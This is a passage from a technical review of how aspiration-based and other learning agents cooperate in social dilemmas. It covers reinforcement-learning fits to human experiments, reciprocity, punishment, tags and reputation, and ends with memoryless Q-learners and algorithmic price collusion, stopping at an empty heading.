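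For two-player games, *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* extends the result for weak responses to networks and to players with different aspirations. The more common action is still the one that gives the higher payoff against a partner who chooses at random, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always defection. Cooperation can become more common than defection only if players have higher aspirations when they defect than when they cooperate. For the caps, the difference would have to exceed one point.

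### Moody cooperation without watching anyone

People in groups often cooperate more after others have cooperated, which researchers call conditional cooperation. In several experiments on networks, people did this only if they had cooperated themselves in the previous round. After defecting, they responded little to their neighbours' choices. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

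Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, reproduced both patterns with simulated aspiration learners who couldn't see anyone else's actions. The patterns can therefore arise without people watching their neighbours and following a rule, although they suggest that people do this. The simulation placed 100 learners on a ten-by-ten grid with its edges joined, so each had four neighbours. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The learners used the Bush-Mosteller rule with Masuda and Nakamura's tanh stimulus and a fixed aspiration level, and took the wrong action 20% of the time.

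The patterns appeared when the aspiration level was between 0 and 1 and players were sensitive enough to payoffs. The arithmetic of a single round helps explain this. Suppose a player has an aspiration level of 0.5, a sensitivity of 0.4 and a 0.5 probability of intending to cooperate:

| Neighbours who cooperated | Payoff if the player cooperated | New probability | Payoff if the player defected | New probability |
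|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.03 |

When more of its neighbours cooperate, a player that cooperated becomes more likely to do so again, while a player that defected becomes less likely to cooperate, because defecting against cooperators earns a high payoff. In the simulations, the effect on defectors was mild or absent, probably because players who had just defected seldom intended to cooperate anyway.

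The same patterns appeared on random networks, in groups of five where everyone played everyone, and when players who always defected made up as much as half the population.

Behaviour in these groups does depend on the aspiration level. Fixed pairs cooperate best with aspirations between P and R, but Ezaki and colleagues found that in groups, players with an aspiration level of 2 behaved in the opposite way to people. When none of their neighbours had cooperated, these players were more likely to cooperate if they had just defected than if they had just cooperated.

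The aspirations that matched people's behaviour were between S and P. In a pair, a player with such an aspiration and total reactions follows the unforgiving GRIM strategy. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to behave like noisy GRIM players because this protects them from constant defectors. However, such low aspirations can also trap players in mutual defection.

### Testing the learners against people

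In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) tested these ideas with 200 students at Hokkaido University in Japan, who played in groups of four. Half stayed in the same group throughout a game, while the other half joined a reshuffled group every round.

Each student played 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and 20 rounds of a public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone started each round with 25 yen. A student who cooperated gave up 15 yen, and each of the other three received 10. Everyone therefore got 40 yen if all four cooperated and 25 if none did, while a lone cooperator got 10 and a lone defector got 55. In the public goods game, students could contribute any whole number of yen up to 25, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6.

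Cooperation fell over time in both games, but stayed higher in the fixed groups. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, students in fixed groups cooperated more after others had cooperated, even if they had just defected themselves. This differs from the moody pattern in earlier experiments. Students were also more likely to cooperate if they had cooperated in the previous round, but this didn't change how strongly they responded to others. Students in reshuffled groups showed no clear response to others' cooperation in this game.

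Horita and colleagues then compared four models. In the first two, a player's cooperation depends on what the others did in the previous round, and in the moody version it also depends on the player's own last action. The other two are the Bush-Mosteller and Roth-Erev learning models. The table shows each model's Akaike information criterion score, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

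| Game and groups | Conditional | Moody | Bush-Mosteller | Roth-Erev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, fixed | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, reshuffled | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
| Public goods, fixed | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods, reshuffled | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

A learning model was the most accurate in every case except the public goods game with fixed groups, where the moody model was. The differences were sometimes modest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with fixed groups, the mean squared error was 0.16 for both learning models, 0.18 for the moody model and 0.22 for the conditional one. Always predicting a 50% chance of cooperation would give an error of 0.25.

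These results are weak evidence that the students were satisficing. The aspiration level that best fitted their choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma was below 10 yen, the lowest possible payoff. In the fitted model, then, every outcome satisfied them, and higher payoffs only made them more likely to repeat their actions. Disappointment, which drives fixed pairs out of mutual defection, played no part in this model. The fit is also hard to reconcile with the simulations on the grid, where the human patterns mostly disappeared once aspirations were well below the lowest payoff.

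Another problem is that the learning models carry forward a separate state for each student, while the conditional and moody models use only the previous round and the same parameters for everyone. Some students may have been more cooperative than others. A learning model's state can reflect such differences, because it depends on the student's past choices, even if the student isn't learning. This could explain why the learning models did so well with reshuffled groups, where students had less reason to respond to what others had just done.

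The students also saw what everyone in their current group had done and earned in the previous round. A model that uses only a player's own payoffs can fit the students' choices well, but this doesn't show that they ignored what the others did and earned. An experiment that hid the other players' choices would test this better.

### When a stable network helps

In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017), Ezaki and Masuda asked when aspiration learners benefit from keeping the same neighbours. They put 100 learners on a ring and either left them in place or shuffled their positions after every round. A player who cooperated lost one point per neighbour and gave each neighbour either two or six points.

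With two neighbours, players cooperated more if they stayed in place when the benefit was six, but staying in place made little difference when the benefit was two. The advantage of staying in place also shrank as the number of neighbours grew. These results broadly match experiments with people, in which fixed networks helped cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio was greater than the number of neighbours.

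Payoffs are averaged over a player's neighbours, which helps explain this. Suppose a cooperator has an aspiration level of 1, as in their main example, and one of its neighbours cooperates. With two neighbours and a benefit of six, it gets 6/2 − 1 = 2 and is satisfied. With six neighbours, it gets 0 and is disappointed. If the benefit is only two, even a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate gets 1, which only matches its aspiration and so doesn't reinforce cooperation. Small groups of cooperators can therefore keep each other cooperating only if one or two cooperating neighbours are enough to satisfy a player.

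### A ceiling on copying

Players who can see others' payoffs could copy whoever is doing well. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that, on average, no more than half of such players cooperate if every defector always earns more than every cooperator and random changes of action favour neither side. This holds even when group members contribute different amounts. The proof starts from a group in which everyone earns the same, so copying favours neither action and cooperation averages one half. Giving defectors higher payoffs can then only make players more likely to copy defection.

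This limit applies even when contributing would benefit the contributor. Suppose eight players can contribute 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 units respectively, and the pot grows by a factor of 10. If everyone contributes except the player with 1 unit, the pot is worth 350 and each player receives 43.75. That player would do better by contributing, since each share would rise to 45, leaving 44 after the contribution. But that player already earns more than anyone else. The player who contributed 8, for example, is left with 35.75. Players who copy the highest earner will therefore stop contributing.

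Foster and colleagues calculated long-run cooperation in public goods games with two to eight players. For each of two copying rules, they tried 28,000 combinations of settings, and average cooperation never exceeded one half. With aspiration learners, it exceeded one half in 90% of the combinations where the pot grew by a factor greater than the number of players. In simulations with 100 players, however, cooperation among aspiration learners only just exceeded one half.

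They exceeded the ceiling only when contributing raised the contributor's own payoff, which removed the dilemma. When the factor was smaller than the number of players, aspiration learners never averaged more than one half either, as Du and colleagues had found. Aspiration-based updating avoids a mistake that copying can cause, but it doesn't solve the public goods dilemma.

Posch found that players who copy a more successful partner can reach full cooperation. This is consistent with the ceiling because those players earn their payoffs in separate pairs, so two cooperators earn more than two defectors. In a public goods game, everyone shares the same pot, so a defector always does better than a cooperator in the same group.

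### Content and discontent agents

Engineers face a related problem when they design systems of many agents, such as wind turbines whose wakes affect one another. Each agent may see only its own output, but the designer wants the whole system to do well. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, give a rule that achieves this without communication. Each agent keeps a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent.

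A content agent repeats its benchmark action, apart from rare experiments. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. After each round, a discontent agent may become content with the action it just took, and a higher payoff makes this more likely. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the probability is *ε* raised to the power (1 − payoff), where *ε* is a small number that also determines how often agents experiment.

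Dividing the payoffs of the caps by 5 gives 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. If *ε* is 0.01, two discontent agents who happen to cooperate both become content with a probability of about 2.5%. If they both defect, the probability is about 0.06%, some 40 times lower. If one of two content cooperators later experiments with defection, the other agent's payoff drops to 0, and that agent almost certainly becomes discontent. It then chooses at random, which changes the experimenter's payoff, so both soon start searching again.

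Marden and colleagues prove that as *ε* approaches zero, agents spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff. This holds for games of any size, provided every subgroup is affected by the agents outside it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the caps, that outcome is mutual cooperation.

The guarantee may have little practical value in large groups. The chance that a content agent experiments in a given round is *ε* raised to a power at least as large as the number of agents. If *ε* is 0.01, that chance is at most 1 in 10,000 for a pair and at most 1 in 10²⁰ for ten agents.

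The proof also assumes a fixed set of agents whose payoffs depend only on their actions. If an agent's partners changed every round, its payoff would often change for reasons unrelated to its actions, and it would repeatedly become discontent. Noise in the payoffs causes the same problem, since even a tiny random change moves the payoff away from the benchmark.

*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) proposes a rule that tolerates small, bounded noise in payoff measurements. Each agent keeps a probability for each action and a slowly moving aspiration level. Every payoff reinforces the action that produced it, but a payoff below the aspiration level reinforces it less. Noise only slightly changes the size of each adjustment, so it can't suddenly make an agent abandon an action.

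Chasparis proves that when trembles are rare and adjustments small, agents spend nearly all their time at Nash equilibria in which each has settled on one action. The theorem still requires a fixed set of agents and positive payoffs. It covers games in which agents can always reach such an equilibrium through a series of moves, each of which benefits the agent making it. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these games, because two cooperators can switch to defection one after the other, and each gains by switching. In the long run, the rule therefore leads to mutual defection.

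*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If one of two cooperating agents defects by accident, it gets 4 instead of 3, which strongly reinforces defection. If one of two defecting agents cooperates by accident, it gets 1 instead of 2, which reinforces cooperation only weakly. Two defecting agents would each get 3 if both cooperated, but their aspirations have fallen to 2, so a payoff of 2 doesn't disappoint them. Under this rule, even a disappointing payoff would not push them away from defection.

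## What tags, reputation and the option to leave add

Aspiration learners cooperate best with a partner they meet repeatedly. Other researchers have looked for mechanisms that let strangers cooperate without repeated meetings. *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) points out that reciprocity, reputation and tags all depend on players who withhold cooperation under some conditions. These mechanisms differ in how much a player must know about its partner. Most of the evidence comes from agents that evolve or plan ahead, so it applies only partly to aspiration learners.

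### Passing on the last encounter

A player who knows nothing about its new partner can still treat that partner the way its previous partner treated it. Biologists call this generalised reciprocity. Barta, McNamara and colleagues sum it up in *Cooperation among non-relatives evolves by state-dependent generalized reciprocity* as "help anyone, if helped by someone". *The Social Contagion of Generosity* distinguishes it from reputation by the order of events. In generalised reciprocity, Carla helps Ann, and Ann then helps Ben. With reputation, Ann helps Ben first, and Carla later helps Ann because of it.

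In *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, Rutte and Taborsky (2007) trained female rats to pull a stick that produced food for a partner. The rats pulled more often for an unknown partner if other rats had recently helped them. People pass on bad treatment too, according to *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity*.

This is close to what aspiration learners do with strangers. Players who copy their last partner's action behave like win-stay, lose-shift players after cooperating, but not after defecting. A copier who defects against a cooperator cooperates in the next round, where a win-stay, lose-shift player would defect again.

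That difference stops defection from multiplying. In a population of copiers, exactly one player copies each action, so the number of cooperators never changes. If Ann defects once against Ben, he defects against his next partner, who defects against somebody else, and so on until someone defects against Ann. She then loses three points, and gains one when she defects in turn. With the payoffs of the caps, her expected net losses cancel her original gain after a round or two in a group of four, but only after about 500 rounds in a population of 1,000.

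This helps explain why *Evolution of cooperation by generalized reciprocity* (2005) found that cooperation could emerge and last when players kept meeting different partners within small groups. In *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity*, Masuda (2011) asked whether the many triangles of mutual acquaintances in large social networks could have the same effect. They did little to help, and larger populations made cooperation less likely.

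In Barta and colleagues' model, by contrast, cooperation can evolve even in large groups. Each individual's decision depends on an internal state that every encounter updates. This state resembles a memoryless learner's tendency to cooperate, but the individuals have no aspiration level, and evolution determines how they respond to their state.

Copiers are also vulnerable to a player who doesn't copy. Each time a constant defector meets a cooperator, that cooperator starts defecting, and the defector never passes on the cooperation it receives. One constant defector among 999 copiers who all start by cooperating would halve cooperation in about 700 rounds.

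### Punishment that spreads

Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that players who know only their own experience can use the spread of defection as a threat. Each player cooperates until a partner defects against it, then defects against everyone permanently. This is GRIM applied to a whole community. A player needs to remember only whether it has switched to defection, but it must also anticipate how its own defection would spread.

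Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, work out how the punishment spreads. The number of defectors can at most double in a round and never falls. Suppose four strangers are cooperating and Ann defects against Ben. In the next round, Ann and Ben have a one in three chance of meeting again. Otherwise they meet the two remaining cooperators, and from then on all four defect.

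Ann gains from defecting only until she runs out of cooperators to exploit. With the caps payoffs, she does better by cooperating if the chance of another round is at least 0.54, compared with one third for a fixed pair. In a population of 1,000, the threshold is about 0.89. This threshold rises slowly with population size because defection spreads exponentially at first.

The threat works only if Ben is willing to carry it out. He might prefer to keep cooperating, since every player he turns into a defector brings the collapse of cooperation closer. Camera and Gioffré prove that punishing is always worthwhile in a population of *N* players if *l* is at least (*N* − 2) times *m*, where *l* is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector and *m* is what two players gain by cooperating instead of defecting. For the caps, *l* is 1 and *m* is 2, so even a group of four doesn't meet this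 condition. But the condition is stricter than necessary, and Ben would do better by punishing in a group of four, however patient he is. In large populations, very patient players may do no better by punishing than by continuing to cooperate.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made the scheme less brittle. One of his devices is a public random signal that sometimes prompts all players to start cooperating again. Camera and Gioffré show that this makes victims more willing to punish, since the damage is temporary. For the same reason, the punishment deters less, so players must be more patient to resist defecting in the first place.

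Kandori worried that "a little bit of noise" would bring cooperation down completely. Ellison proved that versions of the strategy can survive small, independent mistakes, but warned that one "crazy" player who always defected would be harder to deal with. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved that if everyone is rational, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation with anonymous strangers without any records or communication. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) bore out Ellison's warning in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* They proved that cooperation becomes impossible in large anonymous groups if the number of constant defectors is uncertain, whatever strategies the others use and however patient they are.

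Anonymous players can't reward or punish anyone in particular, so a rational player will refrain from always defecting only if one more constant defector would noticeably reduce cooperation overall. When the number of defectors already varies a lot by chance, one more has little effect. Suppose each of 1,000 players has a 5% chance of being a constant defector. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula, the rational players can then average at most about 1.35 points a round, compared with 1 from mutual defection. Smaller groups are more likely to contain no constant defectors. With the same 5% chance, the best group size is on the order of twenty.

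People don't seem to use contagious punishment successfully even when it is available. In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) ran 28 sessions with 344 students, in groups of six or fourteen. Each game had a 90% chance of continuing after every round, and with the payoffs used, contagious punishment could have sustained full cooperation among strangers. Cooperation began at similar rates in fixed pairs and in pairs that were randomly rematched every round. As students gained experience, it rose in the fixed pairs but fell towards zero in the rematched ones. When the experimenters switched a group from one kind of matching to the other, its behaviour soon changed.

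Aspiration learners also spread defection among strangers, which does the same damage as the punishment. But this doesn't deter them from defecting, because a learner like Ann doesn't foresee the collapse of cooperation.

### Leaving a disappointing partner

In conditional dissociation, which Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo studied in 2010, either player may end a partnership after each round without knowing who its next partner will be. If one leaves, both return to a pool of single players who form new pairs at random. Under Out-for-Tat, a common version of this rule, a player stays only if both players cooperated.

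The option to leave lets strangers form lasting pairs without recognising each other. Two cooperators stay together because neither has a reason to go, and each needs to know only that it hasn't left. Defectors keep returning to the pool of unpaired agents, where they mostly meet other defectors.

For example, suppose half of a large population always cooperates, the other half always defects, and everyone follows Out-for-Tat. Suppose also that one in ten cooperating pairs splits up by chance each round. Once the population settles, cooperators meet other cooperators 76% of the time, while defectors meet cooperators only 24% of the time. With the payoffs of the caps, cooperators average 2.28 points and defectors 1.72. If everyone changed partners every round, cooperators would average 1.5 and defectors 2.5.

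Defectors don't disappear, however, because when cooperators are very common, so many of them are in the pool that a defector can exploit a new one almost every round. In this example, the two groups earn the same when about 91% of the population cooperates, so the population would settle there if successful strategies spread. *Cooperation in public goods games* (2017) cites an earlier model in which defectors similarly coexist with players who respond to defection by leaving. In the example here, if fewer than about 9% cooperate, they spend too long in the pool being exploited, and defection takes over.

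The value of leaving depends on what players face afterward. In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb let players end their association and live alone, and found that this helped cooperation if the payoff for living alone was neither too high nor too low. Constant defectors can also help cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention a 1996 model by Ghosh and Ray in which players are reluctant to cheat because cheating would send them back to a pool that includes constant defectors.

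An aspiration learner needs no extra information to decide when to leave, since it can leave whenever its payoff falls below its aspiration level. Suppose win-stay, lose-shift players with an aspiration level of 2 follow this rule. Two cooperators are satisfied and stay together. If only one player defects, the cooperator leaves and switches to defection. Two defectors separate, and both switch to cooperation.

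If half the players cooperate at first, a quarter of the population is in lasting cooperative pairs after one round, a third after two and about 87% after ten. Cooperation would stay at about 50% if players changed partners every round, but here each pair can reach lasting cooperation independently of the others.

Mistakes hurt these players more than they hurt players in fixed pairs. After one player makes a mistake, both switch to defecting and separate, and each has to find a new partner in a pool where most players are defecting. If players make mistakes 1% of the time, they cooperate in a little over 90% of rounds, compared with 97% in fixed pairs. A single player who always defects averages just over 2 points, less than the 2.5 it would get if everyone changed partners every round, because it can only meet players from the pool.

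This calculation doesn't come from a published study, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2014) studied a related kind of aspiration learner and found that aspiration-based partner switching increases cooperation (*Aspiration-Based Partner Switching Boosts Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*). Of the devices that help strangers cooperate, leaving fits aspiration learners most naturally.

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses learners without an aspiration level. A policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed it. In the model, a learner plays several rounds before updating its probability of cooperating, and its partners don't react during those rounds. If learners always stay with their partner or always switch, the population ends up defecting. Staying doesn't sustain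 cooperation here because a partner who doesn't react can't punish defection.

Out-for-Tat can make it costly, since a defector loses its partner. Over two rounds, cooperation gains ground on average if

*b* × (variance of the population's cooperation probabilities) > 2*c*

where *b* is the benefit of having a cooperative partner and *c* is the cost of cooperating. The variance matters because if all players were equally cooperative, a new partner would be as good as the old one and a defector would lose nothing by being left.

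For the caps, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed one quarter, so the left side is at most 0.75 and the condition fails. It can hold only if *b* is more than eight times *c*. Longer partnerships relax this requirement, because a cooperative pair benefits over more rounds. Russell and colleagues used a cost of only 0.1 in their simulations. They also found that a population in which everyone starts at 0.5 can develop a cooperative cluster if the learning rate is high enough, since fast learning makes the players' probabilities drift apart.

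Leaving works less well in groups. *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion* (2021) models a public goods game in which one dissatisfied member is enough to dissolve the group. Everyone then returns to the pool, so the cooperators are separated from each other as well as from the defector.

### Tags

A tag is a visible mark, such as a badge or an accent, that reveals nothing about past conduct. Players can use tags to choose whom to cooperate with, so they need to see their partner's tag but don't need any history.

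In *Cooperation without Memory or Space* (2000), David Hales simulated agents that each inherited a tag and an action, either cooperation or defection. Each agent played a single round with another that had the same tag, or with a random agent if there was no match. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, and tags and actions occasionally mutated. Cooperation became common even though no agent remembered anything.

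This happens because groups with the same tag come and go. Suppose ten cooperators share a tag and one of them mutates into a defector. It gets 4 points, while the others average about 2.67, so its offspring take over the group. Soon everyone with that tag defects and gets 1. Meanwhile, a cooperator whose tag has mutated may have started a new group whose members all get 3, and that group grows as the old one dies out. Cooperation lasts as long as cooperators found new groups faster than defectors take over existing ones, so tags have to mutate more often than actions do.

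In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (2001), Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod gave each agent a tolerance and a tag that could be any number between 0 and 1. An agent helped anyone whose tag differed from its own by no more than its tolerance. Successful agents' tags and tolerances spread. In the main simulation, agents helped in about 74% of encounters.

Roberts and Sherratt objected in 2002 that the model had cooperation built into it. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so agents with identical tags had to help each other. Copies of a successful agent shared its tag, so close relatives always cooperated. When Roberts and Sherratt let agents refuse to help others with the same tag, cooperation collapsed.

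Riolo and colleagues published a reply defending their model, but the objection still limits what the simulation can establish about tags in general. The simulation shows that a tag can direct help towards agents who have to return it, but doesn't explain why they would have to. Hales's agents avoid this problem because they can defect against others with the same tag.

In both models, defectors can still exploit cooperators by copying their tags. A defector who could copy any tag would join each new group of cooperators as soon as it formed and get 4 points from its members until they had all disappeared or turned to defection. Tags therefore help most when they are hard to copy or when defectors are slow to find them.

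The agents in these models inherit or copy their behaviour, so the results provide little direct evidence about aspiration learners. Tags might help such learners by splitting a large population into small groups, because win-stay, lose-shift players reach full cooperation much sooner when there are few of them. At the extreme, two players who share a tag that nobody else has are a fixed pair.

Tags can also be used to hold a whole group responsible for one member's cheating. Duffy and Ochs describe a scheme of Kandori's in which members of one group always meet members of another. If one member cheats, the other group treats everyone in the cheater's group as a cheater. The tag then depends on past conduct, so it is the group's reputation.

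### Reputation

Reputation lets a player respond to how a partner has treated others. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), Nowak and Sigmund gave each player a score that rose when it helped someone and fell when it refused. Players could decide whether to help based on the recipient's score, so a player who refused to help might later get less help from strangers.

Nowak (2006) gives a simple condition for this to work: the chance *q* of knowing a partner's reputation must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit. Suppose everyone helps unless they know that their partner is a defector. A helper pays *c* and receives *b*. A constant defector pays nothing and receives *b* only when its partner doesn't know its reputation, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Helping is therefore better if

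*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*) × *b*, or *q* > *c*/*b*.

Hauert and Stenull (2002) note in *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma* that payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are equivalent to a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Cooperators therefore do better than a constant defector only if players know their partner's reputation more than a third of the time. The defector averages 2.8 points if they know it 40% of the time and 3.1 if they know it 30% of the time, compared with the 3 points that cooperators get from each other.

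*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) discusses how image scoring penalizes justified defection. If Carla refuses to help Ann because Ann is a known defector, Carla's own score falls. Other players may then refuse to help Carla, even though the system depends on someone refusing to help defectors.

Suppose records show only a player's last action, and everyone cooperates with partners who cooperated last time and defects against the rest. Ann defects once by mistake. Her next partner, Carla, defects against her while Ann cooperates. Now Ann's record is clean and Carla's is bad, so Carla's next partner defects against her. The bad record keeps passing from player to player, and every new mistake tends to add another. With any steady rate of mistakes, cooperation eventually falls to 50%.

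A better rule would excuse players who defect against someone with a bad record. Under this rule, players who made mistakes 1% of the time would cooperate in about 98% of rounds if everyone agreed on the records. But observers would have to know the recipient's reputation as well as the player's action, and if they disagreed about that reputation, they would also disagree about whether a defection was justified.

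A related difficulty arises in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024), where players see whether each of a new partner's past interactions succeeded or failed. An interaction always fails if either player defects, and sometimes fails even when both cooperate. A player who justifiably defects against a defector therefore gets another failure on its record and may have to become a defector too.

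The table uses the same game payoffs as the caps and shows the highest average payoffs that their formulas allow for patient players. In the last column, players can refuse to interact with a partner who has a bad record.

| Joint efforts that fail by accident | Fixed pair | Strangers with records | Strangers who can also refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.99 | 2.96 | 2.98 |
| 5% | 2.95 | 2.77 | 2.90 |
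| 10% | 2.89 | 2.39 | 2.78 |
| 15% | 2.82 | 1.00 | 2.66 |

When more than about one in nine joint efforts fail by accident, strangers with records can't sustain any cooperation, while fixed pairs lose little. Letting players refuse a partner recovers most of the difference, because avoiding a defector doesn't count as a failure. These results assume that two partners never settle for mutual defection when cooperating would be stable and better for both. Without that assumption, strangers can sometimes do as well as fixed pairs.

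Recognising individuals is not enough by itself to sustain cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that even when players can identify each other, constant defectors prevent cooperation in groups that are too large for the players' patience, since each player learns about only one partner per round. Much larger groups can cooperate if players share lists of past defectors before they play. Wolitzky (2023) concludes more generally that cooperation in a large community depends on how patient players are relative to how much information the community's monitoring provides per person.

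Researchers still disagree about how far reputation can extend cooperation. Schnell and Muthukrishna modelled a population divided into groups and concluded that reputation alone was not enough for large-scale human cooperation. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, questioned an important assumption of the model, that people seek help only from members of their own group.

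In some of Duffy and Ochs's sessions, students saw their new partner's last action or the average payoff from that partner's last game. Neither did much to help them establish cooperation. One previous action may be too little information to judge a partner by, particularly when it doesn't show whether a defection was justified.

Image-scoring players inherit their strategies, so these results don't show whether aspiration learners could use reputation. Posch has the closest result for learners that judge their own payoffs. In that model, a learner uses its partner's last payoff as its aspiration level. An ordinary aspiration learner's rule doesn't take a partner's record into account. The learner could keep separate tendencies to cooperate with partners who have good records and partners who have bad ones, but it would have to learn from experience that the distinction matters.

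Whatever the learning rule, a reputation has to stay attached to the player who earned it. Under Nowak's condition, players help partners whose reputation they don't know. A constant defector who could change identity before every round would therefore get 4 points each time. Refusing to help unknown partners would prevent this, but then newcomers would get no help until they found someone willing to help first.

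## Q-learning and gradient learners without memory

Most programs that learn by trial and error have no aspiration level. Q-learning, one of the most common methods, estimates a value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest value. It therefore compares actions with each other, rather than comparing a payoff with a standard as an aspiration learner does. Two Q-learners can cooperate for a very long time, even though defecting pays each of them more whatever the other does. Economists disagree about whether this cooperation is stable or a mistake that the learners are slow to correct.

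Economists care whether such learners cooperate because sellers increasingly let programs set their prices. Cooperation between two sellers' programs is collusion, since both keep their prices high and their customers pay more.

### How a Q-learner without memory learns

A stateless Q-learner keeps one number for each action, called its Q-value. After each round, it moves the value of the action it took part of the way towards a target:

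new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (payoff + *δ* × highest current value)

The learning rate, *α*, sets how far the value of the chosen action moves. The value of the other action doesn't change. The discount factor, *δ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the learner gives to future payoffs. In a small share of rounds, *ε*, the learner explores by choosing an action at random. It carries only its two values from round to round, so it is as memoryless as Macy and Flache's players.

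Suppose two such learners play for the caps with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0. Each has an estimated value of 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection. Both cooperate and get 3, so their estimates stay the same. Defecting against a cooperator would yield 4, but their estimates for defection don't reflect this because neither has done it recently.

Now the first player tries defection once. It gets 4, and its value for defection rises from 1 to 2.5. That is still less than 3, so it goes back to cooperating. The partner's value for cooperation drops to 1.5, which is still more than 1, and soon recovers. Some time later, the first player tries defection again:

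| Round | First player's values (cooperate, defect) | Second player's values (cooperate, defect) | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00, 2.50 | 3.00, 1.00 | Defects as an experiment, cooperates | 4 and 0 |
| 2 | 3.00, 3.25 | 1.50, 1.00 | Defects, cooperates | 4 and 0 |
| 3 | 3.00, 3.63 | 0.75, 1.00 | Defects, defects | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | 3.00, 2.31 | 0.75, 1.00 | Cooperates, defects | 0 and 4 |
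| 5 | 1.50, 2.31 | 0.75, 2.50 | Defects, defects | 1 and 1 |
| 6 | 1.50, 1.66 | 0.75, 1.75 | Defects, defects | 1 and 1 |
| 7 | 1.50, 1.33 | 0.75, 1.38 | Cooperates, defects | 0 and 4 |
| 8 | 0.75, 1.33 | 0.75, 2.69 | Defects, defects | 1 and 1 |

From round 8 on, both players defect. If one of them tries cooperating, it gets 0 and values cooperation even less. They can escape mutual defection only if both try cooperating in the same round.

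Here cooperation ended after the player tried defection twice. At a learning rate of 0.05, the same player would need to try it about 20 times. If it did so once every 1,000 rounds, the pair could cooperate for about 20,000 rounds before then.

### Sure to fail, but slowly

Xu and Zhao's *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024, revised August 2026) proves that cooperation of this kind can't last forever if the learners keep exploring. The theorem covers the Prisoner's Dilemma, a class of price wars and some auctions. Without exploration, the two players always end up taking the same action, which may be cooperation. With constant exploration, the share of time they spend in mutual defection approaches 100% as the exploration rate approaches zero.

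The proof counts the experiments needed to enter and leave defection. From any cooperative resting point, a series of single experiments, with time to settle in between, can lead the pair to defection. Leaving defection takes two simultaneous experiments, which are far less likely when exploration is rare. Aspiration learners with an aspiration level of only 0.5 drift into defection for the same reason.

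However, this can take a very long time. In Xu and Zhao's simulations of price competition, the time to reach the competitive price grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor rose.

The discounted payoffs help explain why. With a discount factor of 0.9, two players who always cooperate value cooperation at 30, because they count future payoffs as well as the 3 they get now. Two players who have settled into defection value defection at 10 and cooperation at 9. The pair can't settle into defection until its values have fallen most of the way from 30 to 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would have to fall most of the way from 300 to 100.

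Exploration can also push the values back up. Suppose a player values defection at 20 and cooperation at 15, and it tries cooperating while its partner defects. It gets 0, the worst possible payoff, but its value for cooperation still rises, because the update target, 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, includes the discounted future payoff it expects from defecting.

Exploration therefore both starts the collapse of cooperation and delays it. Xu and Zhao model the process as a random walk towards the competitive price. When both players explore at random, the walk often drifts away from that price, and the time to reach it then grows exponentially with the distance to it. When Xu and Zhao kept even one player from trying unprofitable prices, the walk drifted towards the competitive price, and the players reached it in a manageable time.

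### The case for stable cooperation

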